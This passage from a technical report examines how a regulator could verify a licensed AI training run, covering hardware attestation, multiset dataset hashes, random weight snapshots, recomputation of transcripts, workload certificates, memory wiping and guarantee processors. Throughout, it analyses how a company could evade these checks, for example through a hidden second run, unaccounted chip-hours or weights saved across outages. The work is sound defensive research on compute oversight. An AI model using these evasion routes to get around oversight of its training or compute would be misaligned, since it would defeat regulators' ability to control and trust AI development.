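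These enclaves belong to the CPU, the general-purpose processor that sends instructions to the accelerator. Nearly all training arithmetic happens on the accelerator, so the protection has to extend across the connection between them. In the procedure Nertney and Mandakolathur describe, the accelerator, a GPU, starts in a confidential mode. Software in the CPU enclave and firmware in the GPU then perform a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret key over a line that others can read. The enclave requests a signed report from the GPU, and programs can use the GPU only after the report passes verification.

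From then on, the two chips encrypt everything they send each other. The GPU can't access the enclave's memory, so each chip puts its encrypted data in a shared staging area, called the bounce buffer, for the other to read. Every message carries a tag that the recipient recomputes, so decryption fails if the message was altered. Both chips also count messages, so an old message sent again fails too.

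The enclave can include the GPU's report in the statement that the CPU signs. The regulator then has one document covering both chips.

Nvidia switches off performance counters in confidential mode because an outsider could use them to infer what a workload is doing. A regulator therefore cannot use them to help detect whether a supposedly predictive run is generating text, but could still measure power draw at the cable.

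Nvidia sells this technology mainly to companies that want to keep their models and data secret from whoever operates the machines. A licensing regulator has a harder problem, because the company that wrote the training program may also own the machines, and the regulator does not trust it in either role.

### From loaded software to a trained model

To extend attestation from software to the model, the program that the hardware measures can hash the dataset and starting weights, train the model, and hash the result. It writes all these hashes into a field of the report that software may fill in. The hardware then signs the whole report, which already contains the hash of the program.

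The hardware would sign any hashes that the program gave it, including false ones. The signed hashes are trustworthy only because an inspector can read the program and confirm that it hashes the same data it trains on.

Several projects have built versions of this. AICert, an open-source tool from the French company Mithril Security, used a Trusted Platform Module, a security component that records what software a computer loads, to link a model's weights to its code and data. Such a module doesn't isolate the program while it runs. Laminator did, by running the whole computation inside an SGX enclave on a CPU. This worked for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, but a large language model needs accelerators and usually more data than an enclave's memory can hold.

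*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to language models. The system runs in a TDX virtual machine with an Nvidia H100 GPU. A requester sends a task and a random challenge, and the system loads the inputs, trains the model, and collects the hashes and the GPU's report. The CPU authenticates the resulting report with a code that only its own hardware can compute. Untrusted software on the host then carries the report to a separate Intel enclave, which checks the code and signs a final version for outsiders. The check fails if the host has changed the report.

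The difficult part is the dataset. Training programs usually leave it on disk and read passages in random order. The disk is outside the enclave, so the operator could show one version of a file when the program hashes it and another when the program trains on it. PAL\*M therefore hashes each passage at the moment of use. An ordinary running hash would give a different result for every reading order, which would make comparison with a reference value useless. Chantasantitam and colleagues use a multiset hash instead, which turns each passage b into a number h(b) and multiplies the numbers together:

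MSH = ∏ h(b)^(m_b) mod q

Here m_b is the number of times the program read passage b, q is a large prime, and "mod q" means the remainder after division by q.

For example, take q = 101 and three passages whose numbers are 3, 5 and 7. Their product is 105 in any reading order, and dividing it by 101 leaves a remainder of 4. If the operator swaps the third passage for one whose number is 8, the product is 120 and the remainder is 19. If the program reads the second passage twice, the product is 525 and the remainder is 20. A prime this small would often give different data the same remainder, so PAL\*M uses a 2,048-bit prime, which has more than 600 digits.

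The operator could also return passage 7 when the program asks for passage 3. PAL\*M exposes this by attaching the requested position to each passage before hashing it, so a passage from the wrong position changes the product.

Chantasantitam and colleagues tested the system by training GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, on a collection of books. Hashing passages as the program read them from disk accounted for 5.61% of the total time. When the whole dataset fitted inside protected memory, one hash at the start was enough, and the overhead fell to 0.014%. Both figures exclude the overhead of the enclave itself, because the comparison runs also used TDX.

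The overhead should shrink as models grow, because hashing a passage of 1,024 tokens took about 2.4 milliseconds whatever the model. Training GPT-2 on that passage took 43 milliseconds. In the invented run, it would take one accelerator about 7.7 seconds, so the hashing time would be about 0.03% of the training time. The invented run's 10 trillion tokens might also be kept in memory instead of on disk. At four bytes per token, they take up 40 terabytes, or 32 gigabytes for each of 1,250 eight-accelerator servers.

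Purely mathematical proofs would not require trusting a chip, but they are far slower. Zero-knowledge methods prove that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite one that takes about 15 minutes for a single training iteration of VGG11, a small image-recognition network. At that speed, 100,000 iterations would take nearly three years.

PAL\*M assumes that the operator may control all the ordinary software, the disk and the network, but that Intel's and Nvidia's hardware works as described. Chantasantitam and colleagues used an automated prover to check that no sequence of forged, altered or replayed messages could produce a false certificate under these conditions. The proof treats the CPU and GPU as a single trusted unit and doesn't cover physical attacks or side channels, in which secrets leak through things like timing. These exclusions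 matter more for licensing than for cloud customers, because the party being checked has the machines on its own premises.

### How many chips one environment can hold

PAL\*M used one GPU, while the hypothetical run uses 10,000. Sources disagree about how far confidential computing scales, mostly because Nvidia has expanded it quickly and older documents still circulate.

On Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, a protected environment can hold eight GPUs, but traffic between them over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, is unencrypted. The August 2025 white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur describes encrypted NVLink for up to eight Blackwell GPUs, but Nvidia's release notes from that month listed support for only one Blackwell B200 at a time. Nvidia promised the feature for a later driver in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread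 on its developer forum, and a user later confirmed there that eight-GPU systems worked. The white paper apparently described what the hardware could do before the software was ready.

NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists the standard Blackwell servers, the B200 and B300, for multi-GPU use if all the GPUs in a server belong to the same confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA gives the limit as eight GPUs.

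In October 2026, Nvidia extended confidential computing support to a larger system, the Grace Blackwell NVL72, which links 72 GPUs in one rack, according to *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (界面新闻 [Jiemian News], 2026). It also introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets AI developers run protected workloads directly on dedicated servers and manage the software themselves. Nvidia's current product page for the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 describes a single security domain covering 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them. Nvidia says this rack is in full production.

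The slowdown from confidential computing is less settled. NVIDIA measured throughput losses of 1.0% to 7.5% on B300 GPUs, but only for running a finished model. The best evidence for training comes from Verma and Drean of Tinfoil, a company that sells confidential computing, in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (2026). On eight B300s, they found that a 70-billion-weight model lost 21% of its throughput when they trained all the weights and 30% when they trained only a small add-on. On eight Hopper GPUs, a 31-billion-weight model lost 18% and 32%, respectively.

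Verma and Drean attribute almost all of the slowdown to sending data and commands between chips, since the arithmetic inside the GPU runs at full speed. On the B300, each instruction from the CPU to start a calculation took three to four times as long as usual. Encrypting NVLink traffic on Blackwell also rules out a shortcut in which the switches between GPUs add up the GPUs' results, because the switches are outside the protected area and can't work on encrypted numbers.

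A 21% loss would stretch the invented run from 90 days to 114, or require about 2,700 more accelerators to finish on time. The true figure could differ a lot, because Verma and Drean ran each test only once per mode and adapted existing models on eight GPUs rather than training a new one on thousands. Their explanation suggests that large training steps would lose less speed, since they do more arithmetic per message, but the invented run would also send far more traffic between machines than anything they tested.

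### From one rack to 139

Ten thousand accelerators would fill 139 racks of 72. If each rack is a separate security domain, the regulator receives 139 valid reports and still has to establish that they describe one run. A run could span even more racks, since Google Cloud can connect 80,000 GPUs at one site, according to *Google NVIDIA Extend AI Partnership With Massive Infrastructure Expansion*.

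The racks continually combine their updates to the weights, so one unattested machine could contribute updates based on undeclared data, and the other machines' reports of their own work would still be accurate. To prevent this, every rack would have to check the others' reports before training, accept updates only over encrypted links to those racks, and list every participating rack in its own report.

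In distributed training, each machine can already calculate a multiset hash for its share of the data, and multiplying these hashes gives the hash for the whole dataset. But Chantasantitam and colleagues leave proofs of distributed training to future work, in particular what happens when some of the machines are corrupt.

The run would also have to survive interruptions. Nvidia's GPUs destroy their session keys when they reset, so each restart requires new attestation. The company could save an encrypted snapshot of the weights and training state, and issue a separate certificate for each stretch of the run. The first hash in each certificate would have to match the last hash in the one before. Ten restarts would produce a chain of eleven certificates, and a mismatch between consecutive certificates would show that the model had changed between those stretches.

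### A certificate for the invented run

Suppose engineers have solved these problems and the hardware is sound. The company trains its model from random starting weights, uses each passage of training text once, and gives the regulator one combined certificate.

| Line of the certificate | What it proves |
|---|---|
| 1. The regulator's random number | The run began after the regulator issued the number, because the approved program reads it before the first step. |
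| 2. Reports from 10,000 GPUs | The GPUs are genuine, loaded approved firmware and were in confidential mode. |
| 3. Reports from the CPU enclaves | Genuine processors isolated the program from the machines' operator. |
| 4. Hash of the program | The machines loaded exactly the code that the inspectors read. |
| 5. Hash of the settings and tokenizer | The run used the declared number of steps, batch size and method of turning text into tokens. |
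| 6. Hash of the starting weights | Training began from random numbers that the regulator can regenerate from the published seed. |
| 7. Multiset hash of the dataset | The program trained on every passage in the committed dataset once, and on no others. |
| 8. Hash of the final weights | This exact model came out of the run. |
| 9. Signatures | Nobody has altered the other lines since the hardware signed them. |

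Line 6 goes slightly beyond PAL\*M's training format, which records the model's architecture, the data, the settings, the tokenizer and the result, but has no separate entry for starting weights. PAL\*M's fine-tuning format does include a hash of the original model, so adding one here should be easy.

Together, the nine lines establish provenance. The regulator can later check any model that the company releases under the licence against line 8, which it should match. PAL\*M can also certify individual conversations by signing hashes of the model, the question and the answer, so a customer could check that a reply came from the licensed model. For sessions of 50 prompts, this added between 4% and 11% to the computing time.

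### What is in the hashed data?

Line 7 identifies the dataset but doesn't describe its contents. If the company mixed 20 billion tokens of recorded agent behaviour into its web text, the hash on the certificate would change, but the new hash would not look suspicious. A reinforcement learning run could get an equally valid certificate, with line 7 giving the hash of the text that the model wrote during training. Only someone who read the code behind line 4 could tell that the run used reinforcement learning. NVIDIA tells customers that confidential computing "does not certify a workload by itself".

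To inspect the data, the regulator needs to verify individual passages, but checking a multiset hash requires the entire dataset. The company could also commit to a hash tree, which is built by hashing every passage, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. It could then prove that any one of the run's roughly 10 billion passages belongs to the dataset by revealing that passage and about 34 hashes, which total roughly a kilobyte. The attested program would calculate both commitments from the same data, much as PAL\*M already ties a multiset hash to an ordinary one.

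An enclave could also examine the data without showing it to anyone. PAL\*M can certify that a particular program, run on a particular dataset, produced a particular statistic. The regulator could supply a classifier that recognises agent records and receive only the share of passages it flagged. This suits a company that won't let inspectors see its data at all, but the result depends on the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier catches 90% of agent records and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary text, it would flag 1.00% of a clean dataset and about 1.18% of one with 0.2% agent records. With billions of passages, that gap is far too large to be chance. But the regulator would have to know the false-alarm rate for this company's text very precisely, because an honest company with unusual data could easily produce the same 1.18%.

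### A second run next door

The certificate would be the same even if the company were also training an agent on the 1,000 undeclared accelerators in the next hall, because all nine of its lines depend only on what went into and came out of the attested machines.

Once the company copies the final weights out of the enclave, it can turn them into an agent on any machine, and the certificate still accurately describes how the original model was made. The agent's weights would not match line 8, so the company couldn't publicly pass the agent off as the licensed model. But if the company kept the agent for internal use, the regulator would never receive any weights to compare.

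The declared accelerators raise the same problem. On day 91, the company can restart all 10,000 of them outside confidential mode and train whatever it wants. Attestation lets a company prove what it did on a job it chose to attest, and this company has no reason to attest the second job. To detect that job, the regulator would need certificates or logs that accounted for all the time on every chip.

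## How can logs show that nothing else ran on the chips?

To rule out a second job, a regulator needs records that the company can't omit. In one design, every chip records its contents at random moments, and the company must later explain each record. In another, the chips can't run a job without issuing a certificate for it. Both designs cover only chips that the regulator knows about, so neither would reveal undeclared chips in the same data center.

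### Snapshots at random moments

The random-recording design comes from Shavit (2023), *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* It relies on the fact that each accelerator in a training run holds part of the model's weights in its memory. The weights change with every step and depend on everything the run has done so far, so they work as a fingerprint of the training. Shavit proposes that the chip's firmware collect these fingerprints.

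1. At a random moment, the firmware pauses the chip and copies its piece of the weights to the company's own storage.
2. The firmware hashes the copy.
3. It saves the hash in memory that nothing else can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the regulator trusts. If it uses the server, the chip resumes only after the server confirms receipt.

The chip has to record hashes of the weights in its memory at random moments, because a company that knew the schedule could load harmless weights just beforehand. The regulator initially receives only the hashes, but it can later demand the weights behind any hash and an account of the run that produced them. If a chip had secretly trained an agent, it would hold a hash of the agent's weights, and the company would be unable to show that a permitted run produced them.

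Suppose the company diverts 100 of its 10,000 accelerators to a secret job for 30 days. If each chip saves one snapshot every ten days, the rate Shavit uses as an example, the job would leave about 300 snapshots. If the regulator trusted the chips to report accurately, it could read all the logs remotely and would almost certainly find some of them.

Shavit doesn't assume this much trust, because the company has the chips in its possession and might tamper with the logging. Inspectors therefore examine a random sample of chips for incriminating snapshots and for signs of tampering. If the secret job used a share q of the chips for t days, and each chip takes r snapshots per day, the number of chips to inspect for a detection probability P is

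s = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − q(1 − e^(−rt)))

For the 100 diverted chips and a 95% chance of detection, this gives 314 inspections. Spreading a secret job over more chips doesn't help to hide it, because if the company did the same amount of computing on all 10,000 chips for 7.2 hours, 100 inspections would be enough.

Shavit estimated that finding any run of about 10^25 operations among 10 million chips worldwide would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021.

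The staffing is modest, but the pauses are a bigger problem for a large run. If 10,000 chips each take a snapshot every ten days, together they take 1,000 a day, or about one every 86 seconds. Since the chips work in step, a pause in one can hold up all the others. If each pause lasted a second, the hypothetical run would lose about 1.2% of its time. A regulator could ask for fewer snapshots, but would then have to inspect more chips to catch a short job.

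### From a snapshot to a transcript

To explain a snapshot, the company supplies what Shavit calls a training transcript: the settings, including the random seed, the training data in order, and a series of full snapshots saved during the run. The regulator picks two neighbouring snapshots, W_i and W_(i+k), which are k steps apart. It loads W_i, trains on the data listed for those k steps, and gets its own result, W′_(i+k). The segment passes if

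‖W_(i+k) − W′_(i+k)‖ < ε

meaning that the distance between the two sets of weights is smaller than a tolerance ε. To protect trade secrets, the company first hands over only hashes of the transcript. The recomputation then takes place on a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world.

A transcript can pass recomputation and still be misleading, because recomputation tests only whether the declared work leads to the declared result. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this property faithfulness and distinguishes it from uniqueness, which means that nobody could in practice have produced the transcript without doing that work.

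To help establish that a transcript is unique, Baker and colleagues recommend extra constraints that would be hard for a false one to satisfy. The starting weights and the order of the data should come from random seeds that the regulator can check. The model should also do unusually well on passages it has just trained on, and its performance should improve along the typical curve as it trains.

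Predictive runs are easier to check this way than reinforcement learning, because the chips can log a commitment to all the data and its order before the first step. Nobody knows at that point what weights a chip's later snapshots will contain, so the company can't prepare a false transcript that produces those weights. Shavit saw no obvious way to extend this to reinforcement learning that generates its data during the run.

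Even for predictive training, nobody has proved that these tests would catch every false transcript. Shavit left that as an open problem in 2023, and two years later Baker and colleagues described the available methods as heuristics with limited experimental support. Shavit suggests that regulators keep some tests secret, since a company has to commit to its transcript before it knows how anyone will examine it.

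Shavit also had to leave some chips out of the scheme, because data centres use accelerators for other work, such as climate modelling, which the firmware can't easily recognise. This matters less for a cluster licensed for a single predictive run, because climate modelling on that cluster would be undeclared, just as training an agent would be.

### How much of the run to repeat

Repeating the entire run would take another 21.6 million chip-hours, so the regulator checks a random sample of segments. If a share f of the segments is false, n random checks will find at least one with probability

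1 − (1 − f)^n

Finding a false segment with 95% probability takes 299 checks if 1% of segments are false and about 3,000 if 0.1% are. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the amount of computing being monitored, as Cankaya points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

But longer segments take more computation to check. If the company saves a snapshot every 100 steps, the invented run has only 1,000 segments, and 1% of them is ten. To have a 95% chance of finding one of the ten, the regulator would have to check 258 segments, which is more than a quarter of the run. (This is fewer than 299 because the regulator never checks the same segment twice.) If each segment is a single step, 298 checks cover only 0.3% of the run, but the company then needs a record of the full training state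 before every step.

For a model with 500 billion weights, one full snapshot takes up 6 terabytes, because training software commonly keeps three four-byte numbers for each weight: the weight itself and two running averages that help set the size of the next adjustment. The last column of the table assumes that the regulator has three racks of 72 accelerators, each as fast as the company's own. Together, they could repeat one training step per hour.

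| Snapshot every | Storage | 30-terabyte drives | Segments to check | Share of run repeated | Time on three racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 6 petabytes | 200 | 258 | 25.8% | 2.9 years |
| 10 steps | 60 petabytes | 2,000 | 294 | 2.9% | 4 months |
| 1 step | 600 petabytes | 20,000 | 298 | 0.3% | 12 days |

A compromise that uses fewer resources may be possible if the company can repeat its own training exactly. It would save a snapshot every ten steps but give the regulator a hash of the training state after every step. When the regulator asks for a particular step, the company retrains from the preceding snapshot to rebuild the state, which must match the hash. For 298 requests, the company would repeat about 1,300 steps, or 1.3% of the run, and the regulator would still repeat only 0.3%.

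Sampling works well when many segments are false but poorly when only one is. If a company joined the records of two different runs, for example, the only false segment might be the one at the join. A regulator who checked 258 out of 1,000 segments would have a 26% chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running tests that need little compute on every segment, such as looking for an abrupt jump in the weights, and repeating a few segments in full.

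### Getting exactly the same answer

The tolerance ε is needed because running the same training program twice often gives slightly different weights. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down each time. But 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010, because 1,008 rounds up. An accelerator adds millions of numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary between runs, and the small differences can grow over thousands of training steps.

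A regulator would prefer exact repetition because it could then compare hashes, which are useless if even one bit differs. It also wouldn't have to set a tolerance for mismatches, which a company could use to hide something.

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that much of the apparent randomness isn't random. In tests of finished models on Nvidia chips, results were identical to the last bit, even across separate chips, as long as the type of chip, the software, the number format, the division of work among chips and the batch size stayed the same. The exceptions were a few programs in which parallel calculations add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya also wrote a CPU program that predicted every bit of the output of several kinds of GPU.

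Those results are for running models, but training also involves a backward pass. *DASH* (2026) traces much of the randomness in that pass to attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another. Adding the results in a fixed order makes the calculation repeatable but reduces its throughput by up to 37.9%. Better scheduling made the repeatable backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast. *DASH* also reports that repeatable training is increasingly standard practice at companies because it helps them find out why a run went wrong.

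The most complete demonstration is *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a small language model whose predictive training run anyone can repeat bit for bit, from the starting weights to the final ones. Its developers published the data, the code and a snapshot for every 100 steps. Anyone can check any step on an ordinary computer with an Nvidia chip, an Apple chip or just a CPU. But the matrix multiplications that make up most of the work ran several times slower than in standard software.

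A regulator might need less overhead than *OPEN-1B*, which has to give the same answer on very different hardware, because the regulator could buy the same type of accelerator as the company and copy its settings. To repeat steps on a few racks instead of 10,000 chips, the regulator would still need software that adds up the results in the original order. Switching on the repeatable mode in the company's training software wouldn't be enough either. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that results can vary even with such settings on.

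If making the hypothetical run repeatable slowed it by only 5%, that would add about 1.1 million chip-hours. The regulator's 298 single-step checks would use about 64,000. Most of the extra computation for exact checking would therefore come from the original run, which makes work like *DASH* more valuable to a licensing scheme than a more efficient way to recompute steps.

Researchers have also made some reinforcement learning repeatable. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), engineers cut the throughput lost to making text generation repeatable from about 61.5% to 34.35%, then extended the method to a full reinforcement learning run. A Scientist AI trained as a flow network would need a similar method, because it learns from its own samples.

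Exact repetition can give some evidence that a chip wasn't doing extra work. Cankaya found that adding another item to a batch often changes the rounding of the others, so an undeclared item could show up as a mismatch. But when the models processed prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, the batch size made no difference to the results.

### A certificate for every job

Recomputation can show that the declared steps took place, but not what the chips did between those steps or before and after the run.

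Baker and colleagues therefore outline "comprehensive" workload certificates, which the chips would issue for every job whether or not the company wanted them. The scheme depends on secure boot that the company can't switch off without leaving evidence. Only approved system software can then control the chip. That software does the following:

1. When the company loads a job, it must declare whether the job is training or running a model, and where in memory the weights and data will be.
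2. The system software checks the declaration against the code and against what happens as the job runs.
3. The software, or a trusted cluster that receives its records later, checks that the job follows the rules.
4. The chip signs a certificate and records that the certificate exists.

The fourth step makes it hard to hide a job. Each chip could keep a count of its certificates in storage that only the system software can change. If a chip reports a count of twelve and the company hands over eleven certificates, the regulator knows that one is missing. As in remote attestation, the request for the count includes a fresh random number.

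Baker and colleagues suggest several alternatives that a regulator could combine with the counter. A chip with continuous power could keep its certificates in ordinary memory, along with a password that the regulator gave it at startup. If anyone restarts the chip, the password disappears. A chip could also slow down unless the regulator confirms that it has received the latest certificates. Or each certificate could record how many chip-hours the job used, so the regulator can compare the total with the time available.

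These certificates would guard against a company waiting until day 91 and restarting its accelerators outside confidential mode. If the chips only ever accept approved system software, the restarted machines still issue certificates. As a backup, Baker and colleagues propose an irreversible hardware counter that goes up with every clock cycle the chip runs without approved software. The regulator would only have to check that the counter still read zero.

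The system software must also identify the other chips in the cluster. Otherwise, a chip that issues no certificates could do undeclared work alongside chips that issue them. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip request proof from the others that they run the same software.

Nobody has built the full system. The second step is the hardest, because a company might disguise its weights or data. Baker and colleagues list finding a reliable way to check the declarations as an unsolved research problem. A more detailed log of individual operations might help if a separate processor could analyse it. The narrow licence also makes the task easier, because on a cluster that may run only one approved program, the system software can compare the hash of whatever the company loads with the hash on the licence, and refuse or report anything that doesn't match.

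### The missing 1%

Adding up chip-hours seems the simplest of these checks, but it has to be extremely accurate. If the certificates account for 99% of the hypothetical run's 21.6 million chip-hours, 216,000 chip-hours are still unaccounted for, even though that is less than one day of the 90-day run.

That is more than some well-known reasoning models needed for their reinforcement learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in a 2025 *Nature* paper that its R1 model took about 147,000 chip-hours: 101,000 for a first version trained by reinforcement learning alone, 5,000 to create more training examples, and 41,000 for the final model. It used H800 chips, which do arithmetic about as fast as those in the invented run. To rule out a job of that size, the regulator would have to account for more than 99.3% of the time.

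Later figures are of the same order of magnitude. MiniMax, another Chinese company, reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning for its M1 model took three weeks on 512 H800s, or about 258,000 chip-hours. Later that year, the Allen Institute for AI continued the reinforcement learning of its largest Olmo 3 reasoning model for another 21 days on 224 chips, or about 113,000 chip-hours. Leading companies probably use far more chip-hours on their best systems, but a regulator has to worry about the smallest job that could produce a dangerous agent.

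The comparison somewhat overstates how useful the gap would be to a cheat. DeepSeek's model uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, while the invented model uses all 500 billion. The same reinforcement learning would therefore take roughly 13 times as much arithmetic on the invented model, or about 2 million chip-hours, and the missing 1% would cover only a ninth of that. But the company could use the missing time to train a smaller model instead.

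Certified time can also hide unused capacity. If the company declares 78 seconds for a step that the program could finish in 74, the difference adds up to about 1.1 million chip-hours over the run, five times the missing 1%. The regulator can look for this by timing some steps on the same kind of hardware. It would still need to estimate how much slower the program should run on 10,000 chips than on a few hundred, and Baker and colleagues list such estimates as an open research problem.

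### Honest logs have gaps

A company that follows all the rules would struggle to account for 99% of its chips' time. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's cluster of 16,384 H100s had 466 interruptions over 54 days, of which 419 were unexpected. Most of the unexpected ones came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The period covers 21.2 million chip-hours, almost the same as the invented run.

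Meta reported that the cluster still spent more than 90% of its time on effective training. That was a good engineering result, but it leaves up to 2.1 million chip-hours in which the cluster made no progress. A regulator who treated all of that time as suspicious would be accusing an honest company of hiding as much computing as 14 DeepSeek-R1 training runs.

Some of the lost time would produce certificates, because after a crash the program returns to its latest snapshot and repeats the steps it has lost. The log should then contain those steps twice. At other times the chips would log nothing because they were switched off, restarting or broken. Staff also replace faulty chips, so the regulator has to track each chip that leaves the building. Shavit's proposal includes a directory of who owns every chip, which would have to record damage as well as sales.

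Fortunately, each gap is short. If Meta's cluster lost 10% of its time, an average interruption lasted about 17 minutes, or roughly 4,600 chip-hours across the cluster. A secret job as large as DeepSeek-R1's would need about 32 such gaps and would have to store its weights between them. A regulator could look for such a pattern instead of demanding a perfect log. It might require an error report for every outage and limit the total unexplained time. It could also compare the log with measurements from outside the chips. For example, in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used supply-current readings to detect hidden training within seconds, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes using hashed network traffic.

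Errors also affect recomputation. If a stray particle flips a bit in memory during one step, the company's record of that step will be accurate but impossible to reproduce. In his working paper, Cankaya notes that a mismatch alone doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a malfunction or a mistake in the checking software. A regulator that excuses every mismatch as a malfunction no longer deters anyone, but treating each one as a violation will lead to false accusations that soon destroy the agreement.

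Cankaya proposes measuring, before the scheme starts, how often honest systems fail, and agreeing on a series of increasingly detailed investigations for when something doesn't match. It could help that a single bit flip has a recognisable pattern, in which the segment containing it fails but the segments on either side pass. The later segments pass because they start from the altered state. After one failure, the regulator could check the neighbouring segments and a new random sample from elsewhere in the run. This wouldn't prove that the failure was innocent, but it would limit how much of the run could be false.

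### Starting with an empty memory

A regulator could try to make sure that the results of secret work don't survive, instead of trying to explain every minute. In memory wiping, the company overwrites everything stored in the cluster and then proves that it did. A wipe before the run would remove any agent weights or undeclared data already on the machines. The company would then load only the committed code, data and starting weights. After the run, it would export the licensed model and wipe the cluster again, which would destroy anything a hidden job had left behind.

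The basic method is to fill the memory with data that the regulator knows and then ask for randomly chosen blocks. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024) analyses this method mathematically. The company can answer only if it has kept the data, and if the data fill the memory, there is no room for anything else. The answers must arrive too quickly for the machine to have fetched them from somewhere else.

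Sending enough random data to fill a cluster would be slow. The engineering company Amodo Design instead had the machines generate the data themselves in its first test, as samdorey describes in *Memory Wipes*. The regulator sends a short random seed, and the machine calculates the value for each location n from the values at several earlier locations p_1 to p_k:

L(n) = H(n ∥ L(p_1) ∥ … ∥ L(p_k))

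If the company deleted a value to free up space, it would have to recalculate a long chain of earlier values to get it back. Amodo assumed a time limit of one millisecond, in which its CPU could calculate about 41,000 hashes, and arranged the calculation so that recovering a missing value would take at least 65,536 hashes.

Amodo first tried this on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer, and wiped more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory as well as an attached drive. It then timed the method on a server with Nvidia H200 accelerators. The simplest version would have taken about 61 hours to fill 130 gibibytes, because the machine had to calculate about 2,000 values for each one it kept. Dividing the memory into small chunks made the process much faster. From these measurements, Amodo estimates that wiping the working memory of a GB200 tray, which holds four GPUs, would take about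 43 minutes.

Disks are far slower. Amodo's one-terabyte drive was advertised at 4,000 megabytes per second, but it slowed down after about 12 gibibytes and took an hour and 35 minutes to fill. At that rate, filling the 15 terabytes of storage in a GB200 system would take about 24 hours, although writing to several drives in parallel might reduce this.

If every tray in the invented cluster could be wiped at the same time, clearing the working memory would take about 7,200 chip-hours, or 0.03% of the run. Wiping the disks too would raise this to 240,000 chip-hours, which is more than the missing 1%. Wiping before and after the run would be practical, especially if the company kept its disks outside the cluster. But wiping the working memory after each of the 466 interruptions would take about two weeks in total, which is too long to be practical, so a secret job could still save its weights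 from one gap to the next.

The machines have to be wiped at the same time, because otherwise the company could move data from one that hasn't been wiped yet to one that has. Amodo hasn't yet tested this on a large cluster, and it has no method for wiping the memory in network switches.

A machine also cannot overwrite the software that is carrying out the wipe. Amodo expects to reduce the memory left unwiped to less than one gibibyte. That is tiny for one machine, but 10,000 accelerators would fill 2,500 trays. If each tray kept a full gibibyte, the cluster would have 2.7 terabytes left over, more than the one terabyte that the invented model takes up at two bytes per weight.

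## How would a processor beside the chip check the rules automatically?

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would check the work during the run and send out little more than a signed statement that the run followed the rules. Logs and recomputation, by contrast, leave a regulator with a lot to do after the run, and the company eventually has to show someone its weights. Petrie and colleagues described the flexHEG in the first of three linked reports from 2025. The idea came from one of the coauthors, David Dalrymple, who goes by Davidad.

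The third report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), mentions the Scientist AI paper by Bengio and colleagues. It suggests that developers could avoid general agency and build AI "purely for epistemic functions", and that flexHEGs might one day verify this.

### A processor on the data path

A flexHEG adds a guarantee processor to an accelerator and encloses both chips to protect them from tampering. The guarantee processor is a general-purpose processor, much simpler than the accelerator, so its designers can publish the whole design without revealing the accelerator maker's secrets. It needs a reliable clock, a source of random numbers and a private key for signing. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest giving it about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell GPU, enough to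 repeat the work of one of the GPU's 192 main processing units.

The guarantee processor could read the list of kernels sent to the accelerator and the accelerator's memory, which holds the weights and intermediate results. It could also read network traffic, performance counters and power draw. These readings are only as trustworthy as the parts they come from. For example, a memory reading that passes through several other components is accurate only if all of them work correctly.

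Petrie and Aarne favour a design called an interlock, in which all data and instructions must pass through a flexHEG component to reach the accelerator. The verifier can then treat the accelerator as a black box. The verifier can also see how data move between chips, which matters because any one chip in a training run, viewed alone, appears to do only standard matrix multiplication.

The easiest place to add an interlock to existing machines is the network interface controller, the card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster. But in a rack of 72 linked GPUs, this card handles only the traffic that enters or leaves the rack. One rack running for 90 days provides about 156,000 chip-hours, slightly more than DeepSeek reported using for R1. To cover work that stays inside a rack, an interlock on the card would also have to read the GPUs' memory. Recording the card's traffic at full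 speed is also difficult. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a survey of ways to prove what an AI system computed, lists commitment on the network data path as one of seven open problems.

The guarantee processors also control which chips can work together. Before a run, the company declares which chips will send data to which others. Each guarantee processor generates a random key and sends it, encrypted, to the permitted recipients. It then encrypts everything its accelerator sends, so only those recipients can read it. In the invented run, this would join 10,000 accelerators into one closed group. The 1,000 undeclared accelerators in the next hall couldn't contribute to the licensed run or read its traffic, but they could still run their own job.

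### What the encryption would cost

Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost for an H100, which can do 1.98 × 10^15 simple 8-bit operations per second. Encrypting a byte and protecting it against alteration takes about 75 operations, so

share of computing power = bytes per second × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15)

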